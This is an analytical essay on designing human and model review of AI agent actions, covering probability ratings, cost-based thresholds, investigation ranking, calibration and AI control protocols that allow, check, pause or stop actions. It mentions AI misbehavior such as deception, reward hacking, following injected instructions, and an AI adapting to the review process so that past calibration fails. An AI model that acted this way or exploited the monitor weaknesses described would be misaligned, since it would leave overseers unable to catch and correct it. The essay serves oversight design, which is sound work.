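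Paying reviewers by a proper scoring rule makes honest reports the best strategy, but it barely rewards effort when bad cases are rare. Suppose the company pays $10 per transcript, minus $10 times the squared error. Ana would earn only $34 more than Ben over 1,000 transcripts, although she reads them and he enters 2.4% every time. If the company paid 100 times as much for beating Ben's score, Ana would gain about $463 for each bad case she rated 30% and lose about $89 for each harmless case she rated the same, so her pay would depend heavily on luck. Practice sets seeded with more bad cases would reward careful reading more reliably.

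A company should base any payment to reviewers on seeded cases and random audits. If it scored only the cases that reviewers rated highly enough to investigate, reviewers could avoid a bad score by rating doubtful cases slightly lower. It also shouldn't offer a prize for the best score, because a reviewer in second place might have a better chance of winning by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe.

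Some professionals object to being scored at all. A report from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, records the argument that intelligence analysts often have to warn of future possibilities, and will warn too late if they wait until they are confident. This is a good objection to scoring yes-or-no predictions but a weaker one to scoring probabilities, because a reviewer can warn early by reporting a 4% probability and still have an excellent record if most of the events given that probability don't happen.

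### Numbers or words

A form could offer labels such as "unlikely" and "very likely" instead of numbers, but people may use the same label for very different probabilities. In the Canadian unit, about 16% of forecasts used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert into numbers. The unit used its numbers only internally and left them out of the finished reports. According to an article in Policy Options, the numbers helped analysts remember what their words were supposed to mean and made it possible to check accuracy later.

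Verbal labels lose the most information at low probabilities, where reviewers need the most detail. The Canadian scale paired "very unlikely" with 10% and had nothing between that and 0%. If Ana had to use one label for everything below 10%, her 5% and 0.5% ratings would become a single group of 960 transcripts, and her AUC would fall from 0.86 to 0.74. Eight of the 12 bad cases in that group are among the 160 transcripts she rated 5%, but an investigator could no longer tell which 160 those were.

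Reviewers who dislike typing numbers could choose from a list such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, with a short description beside each. The company should settle on the list early, because people adapt their answers to the options they see, and a correction fitted to one form may be wrong for another.

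## From a probability to a decision

To turn a probability of misbehavior into a decision, a company has to weigh the harm of stopping a harmless action against the harm of letting a bad one through. When a bad action would do great harm, the company can be right to stop an agent that is almost certainly doing nothing wrong.

### When to stop an action

Suppose stopping a harmless action costs *C*, missing a bad one costs *L*, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability that an action is bad is *p*, stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C* and allowing it has an expected cost of *pL*. The company should stop the action when *pL* is the larger of the two, which happens when

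*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. Stopping it needlessly would waste $500 of an engineer's time, and a wrongful deletion would cost $50,000 to repair. The threshold is 500 / 50,500, or about 1%.

Doctors have long had an equivalent rule for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *C* gives the formula above.

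Suppose a reviewer reports 0.3% for the deletion when 3% is right. At 0.3%, allowing the deletion appears to cost $150 on average and stopping it about $499, so the company allows it. The true expected costs are $1,500 and $485, so the reviewer's error costs the company $1,015 on average. Nobody will notice the mistake in the 97% of cases where the deletion is harmless. If the reviewer had reported 30%, the error would have cost nothing, because 3% and 30% are both above the threshold.

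The threshold should vary with the harm an action could do. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a credit card company that loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% when it approves a legitimate one. The company gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. With these figures, it should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%. Most of the payments it refuses near these thresholds will be legitimate.

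*L* should include only the harm that acting would prevent. When a reviewer reads a transcript after the agent has finished, some of the damage is already done. If taking down an uploaded file would prevent only a fifth of a $50,000 loss, *L* is $10,000 and the threshold rises to 4.8%.

The company should also avoid counting severity twice. A reviewer might raise a rating from 1% to 5% because the folder holds irreplaceable backups. If the company has already lowered its threshold for the same reason, it will stop too many deletions. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent, and so count the same harm in both the probability and the consequences.

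Managers may find it hard to put a price on a missed case, but they can check a proposed threshold by calculating the cost it implies. As *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, treating patients once their risk reaches 5% implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone needlessly. Similarly, if a needless stop costs $500, stopping deletions only above 5% implies that a wrongful deletion costs about $9,500. If the manager thinks the true cost is higher, the threshold should be lower.

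### Fifty investigations

Staff time often limits how many transcripts a company can investigate. Suppose the company can investigate only 50 of the 1,000 transcripts that Ana rated. Of the 40 she rated 30%, 12 were bad, as were 8 of the 160 she rated 5% and 4 of the 800 she rated 0.5%.

If her form had recorded only a flag for each case she rated 5% or more, the company would have 200 flagged cases and no way to choose among them. Picking 50 at random would find 5 bad cases on average. With her probabilities, the company would investigate the 40 cases rated 30% and 10 of those rated 5%, and would find about 12.5 bad cases.

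| Investigations | Bad cases found, choosing at random from the 200 | Bad cases found, taking the highest-rated first |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 12 |
| 50 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 |

If the company chose cases at random, it would need 125 investigations to find 12.5 bad cases, so Ana's ranking saves it 75 investigations. A company that can investigate all 200 cases gains nothing from the ranking. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) studies the same trade-off in social programs and concludes that expanding the capacity to screen people can matter more than improving prediction. Here, extra capacity helps little once the company has opened the 40 highest-rated cases, because finding each additional bad case takes 20 more investigations.

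This also means that random audits cause the company to miss few additional bad cases. If it used the last 10 investigations in each batch on transcripts that Ana had rated 0.5%, it would find about half a bad case fewer per batch on average. Over many batches, it would learn whether those low ratings were right.

The improvement from 5 to 12.5 comes entirely from ranking. Carl rated the same three groups 60%, 20% and 2%, and taking his highest-rated cases first would find the same number. Apollo Research says that a monitor model's ranking is enough to pick out the worst 50 transcripts, but that its scores must be accurate in absolute terms if everything scored above 8 is sent to review.

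A single ranking can leave out whole kinds of misbehavior. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (2025) tested a system that predicted nine symptoms in people receiving cancer treatment. To keep alarms to 10% of treatments, the researchers tried the same risk threshold, 41%, for every symptom. The system then raised no alarms for anxiety or nausea, which worsened least often. If log tampering is much rarer than careless deletion, it may likewise never reach the top 50. A company could reserve a few investigations for each serious kind of misbehavior, or rank cases by probability multiplied by harm.

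### What calibration adds

Carl's ratings work as well as Ana's for filling a fixed number of places, but not for applying the 1% threshold. Suppose the 1,000 cases are actions the company can still stop, with the same costs of $500 and $50,000.

| Reviewer | Actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Bad actions missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 200 | 180 | 4 | $290,000 |
| Ben | 1,000 | 976 | 0 | $488,000 |
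| Carl | 1,000 | 976 | 0 | $488,000 |

All of Carl's ratings are above 1%, so the company would stop everything. It would do the same with Ben's ratings, which are 2.4% for every case. Carl knows much more than Ben, but his miscalibration makes that knowledge useless for this decision. Correcting his ratings would save the company $198,000.

The same thing happened with real medical data in *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*. The established Framingham model ranked people by their risk of high blood pressure about as well as newer models did, but it overestimated that risk. Acting on its higher predictions could be worse than treating nobody. After a simple recalibration that didn't change the ranking, the model performed nearly as well as the best new one.

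A company can check whether a threshold is useful without drawing a full calibration curve. According to *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, acting only on the cases above a threshold is better than acting on none exactly when the share of bad cases among them is higher than the threshold, and better than acting on all cases exactly when the share of bad cases among the rest is lower than the threshold. Ana passes both checks at a threshold of 1%, because 10% of the cases she rated above it are bad, compared with 0.5% of those she rated below it. The second check requires investigating some of the cases she rated below 1%.

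Calibration also helps a company decide how many investigations to pay for. Suppose each one costs $3,000 and finding a bad case prevents $50,000 of harm. The company pays the $3,000 whatever it finds, so an investigation is worthwhile when the probability is above 3,000 / 50,000, or 6%. The company would investigate 40 cases if it relied on Ana's ratings, fewer than the 50 it had planned. It would investigate 200 if it relied on Carl's, because he rated the next 160 cases 20%. The extra investigations would cost $480,000 and prevent $400,000 of harm.

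After the 50 investigations, managers will want to know how many bad cases they have left unexamined. Ana's ratings for the remaining cases add up to 11.5, which is right on average, while Carl's add up to 46.

Miscalibration can even put cases in the wrong order when a company combines queues from different reviewers. Suppose Finn rates another 1,000 transcripts just like Ana's, but gives the three groups 90%, 40% and 4%. If the company can investigate 100 cases across the two queues, it would choose Finn's 40 highest-rated cases and 60 of those he rated 40%. It would find 15 bad cases and investigate none of the 40 cases that Ana rated 30%. If both reviewers' ratings were calibrated, it would find 25 bad cases.

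The same problem arises when cases differ in how much harm they could do. If one case has a 30% chance of a $10,000 loss and another has a 5% chance of a $50,000 loss, the expected losses are $3,000 and $2,500, so the company should investigate the first case first. Carl would rate these cases 60% and 20%, which would make the expected losses appear to be $6,000 and $10,000, and the company would investigate them in the wrong order.

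A monitor model can rank cases well even when its probabilities don't work as thresholds. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that gives probabilities for ten kinds of AI misbehavior, including deception and reward hacking. The model's median AUC was 0.886, but its probabilities were not reliable as thresholds because their average didn't match the base rate in each test set. The paper recommends choosing a new threshold for each setting from ten cases with known answers. That helped where the model had flagged too little, but it slightly worsened the results on the test sets with the most trustworthy answers. Ten cases would be far too few for a stream where 1% are bad.

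Gao (2026) found a more extreme gap in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. One monitor used an AI agent's internal activity to predict whether the agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 bad ones. Two related monitors with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% and 20%. Gao had set a minimum of 40 bad cases in advance and treats the test as too small for firm conclusions. Even so, nobody could have predicted those results from the AUC.

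Gao also calculates that a company needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the threshold it sets will keep false alarms to 5%. By the same formula, a 1% limit requires 299 cases. Meeting such a limit doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch anything.

### More than two responses

A company can also investigate an action before deciding whether to allow or stop it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for doctors who can order a test before deciding on treatment. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one. Between the two, the test is worthwhile because its result could change the decision.

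An AI control protocol is a set procedure for deciding whether to allow, check or stop the actions of a possibly untrustworthy AI. It could use suspicion probabilities in the same way. The next table adds two intermediate responses to the deletion example, using invented figures for costs and accuracy. One is a second review, in which another person reads the case while the agent waits briefly. The other is a pause, in which the company holds the action for longer and checks with the engineer who assigned the task.

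| Response | Cost of checking | Bad actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Cheapest when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $0 | 0% | 0% | Below 0.2% |
| Second review | $50 | 90% | 10% | 0.2% to 2.5% |
| Pause and ask | $200 | 99% | 2% | 2.5% to 29% |
| Stop | $0 | 100% | 100% | Above 29% |

The last column comes from comparing expected costs. At 3%, for example, a second review costs $50 for the reader's time, $150 for the chance of missing a bad action (0.03 × 0.1 × $50,000) and about $49 for the chance of stopping a harmless one (0.97 × 0.1 × $500), or about $249 in all. By the same calculation, a pause costs about $225, stopping costs $485 and allowing costs $1,500, so a pause is best.

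With these four responses, the company would stop the 40 actions that Ana rated 30%, pause the 160 she rated 5% and send the 800 she rated 0.5% for a second review. The total expected cost falls from $290,000 to about $151,000, including the cost of the checking.

Intermediate responses also make errors in the probabilities less expensive. The reviewer who reported 0.3% instead of 3% would now send the deletion for a second review when a pause would have been better. The error would cost about $24 on average instead of $1,015. A company that doubts its reviewers' calibration therefore has a good reason to add a cheap check between allowing and stopping.

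The second reviewer may be less useful than the table suggests. The table is calculated as if this person were equally likely to spot any bad action, but colleagues with the same training may overlook the same things, as the previous section explained for combined reports. A second review could be more useful, however, if it produced a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that treating a graded medical test as if it had only two results leads doctors to test too little. Treating it this way means using a fixed cutoff, although the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test.

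Pausing an agent can also cause harm. If the agent is halfway through repairing a live system, a pause may leave the system broken. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a checkpoint with no exceptions can become unsafe when delay is the greater danger. It also notes that the number of available reviewers limits the choice of threshold.

False alarms also add up within a task. Gao calculates that if a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 40% of harmless tasks that contain ten actions. A company that sets its threshold by looking at single actions could therefore interrupt harmless tasks too often. It should estimate the harm from interruptions over whole tasks.

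All of these calculations rely on future cases resembling past ones. If an AI adapts to the review process, cases that look harmless may turn out to be harmful more often than before, and probabilities that were well calibrated may no longer be. Medicine offers less guidance here, since diseases don't respond to a doctor's choice of threshold. The company should keep auditing cases at every level of suspicion, and treat a long record of good calibration as evidence about the AI systems and conditions that produced it.

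### The case for a simple flag

Yes-or-no flags are quick, which matters most when an agent is waiting for permission to act. They also avoid false precision. Ana's 0.5% rating, for example, looks exact, but the true rate for those 800 cases could still be above the 1% threshold, so the company can't tell from her record whether to stop them.

Flags also make responsibility clearer, because a reviewer who presses "stop" has made the decision. If the reviewer instead reports 4%, someone else has to decide, and the case may sit in a queue if nobody has settled what happens at 4%. *From perception to response* (2026), a review of devices that monitor hospital patients, describes a similar shift. When nurses reviewed trends on a schedule instead of receiving alarms, there were fewer immediate alerts, but catching a problem depended on the scheduled review. A company that collects probabilities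 should decide in advance how to respond to each range, so that whoever set the thresholds is responsible for them and the reviewer is responsible only for the judgment.

When the company has only one possible response and its threshold rarely changes, a flag may be all it needs. If Ana had flagged only the cases she rated 30%, the company would have opened 40 cases and found 12 bad ones. Using her full ratings, it would have opened 10 more cases and found half a bad case more. The single strict alarm in *Do we really need more stages?* also did well, even though a strict alarm misses more real faults than a lenient one.

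This works only if reviewers know where the threshold is. If they are told to "flag anything suspicious", each reviewer has to choose a threshold. "Flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being bad" is a much better instruction. But reviewers still have to recognize a 1% chance, so they need calibration as much as before, and flags make it harder for the company to check how well calibrated they are.

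A flag also fixes the threshold at the time of the review. If the company later learns that wrongful deletions cost ten times as much as it thought, it can apply a new threshold to old probabilities, but with flags it would have to review the unflagged cases again. Apollo Research prefers scores to yes-or-no answers partly because scores let whoever uses a monitor, rather than its designer, decide how much risk to accept.

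### Four or five levels

A scale with a few levels could keep most of the speed of a flag and much of the information in a probability. Research on alarms gives some support for this. In *The more the better?*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) had 48 people work with alarm systems that had three, four or five levels, including one for "no problem". People made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but five were no better than four. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) describes a driving-simulator study in which distracted drivers trusted graded warnings more than all-or-nothing ones and made fewer inappropriate responses. People in both experiments read levels assigned by a machine, whereas reviewers would have to assign the levels themselves, which may be harder.

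The choice of levels matters more than their number. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested software that uses a limited set of risk levels to warn when an AI agent is heading for failure. When false alarms were limited to 10%, the software raised no alerts in 25 of 48 test runs. Too many successful tasks had reached the highest risk level, so alerting even at that level alone would have exceeded the limit.

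Reviewers' levels could fail in a similar way. If the highest level were "5% or more", it would contain 200 of Ana's cases, and a company with 50 investigations would again have to choose among them at random and would find 5 bad ones. Levels of equal width, such as 0–25% and 25–50%, would have the same drawback as broad verbal labels, because they would merge her 5% and 0.5% ratings.

It would be better to place the boundaries where the company's response changes. In the deletion example, that gives four levels, divided at about 0.2%, 2.5% and 29%. Ana's three groups would fall into three different levels, so the company would still find 12.5 bad cases with 50 investigations. Real ratings would vary more within each level, so the company would lose some detail. A fifth level could separate out cases that call for an immediate investigation as well as a stop.

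Levels are also easy to correct. If 5% of the cases that a reviewer puts in the second-highest level turn out to be bad, the company can use 5% for that level in its calculations, whatever range is printed on the form. The company needs a record for only four or five levels, though the lowest will still require a large audit.

No scale will work for the most harmful actions. If a wrongful deletion could cost $5 million, then by the same calculation an action would need a second review whenever the chance of misbehavior was above about one in 45,000. Reviewers can't reliably distinguish that from one in 4,500, and no company will have enough investigated cases to check their estimates. The company should therefore require a second review of every such action, however innocent it looks.
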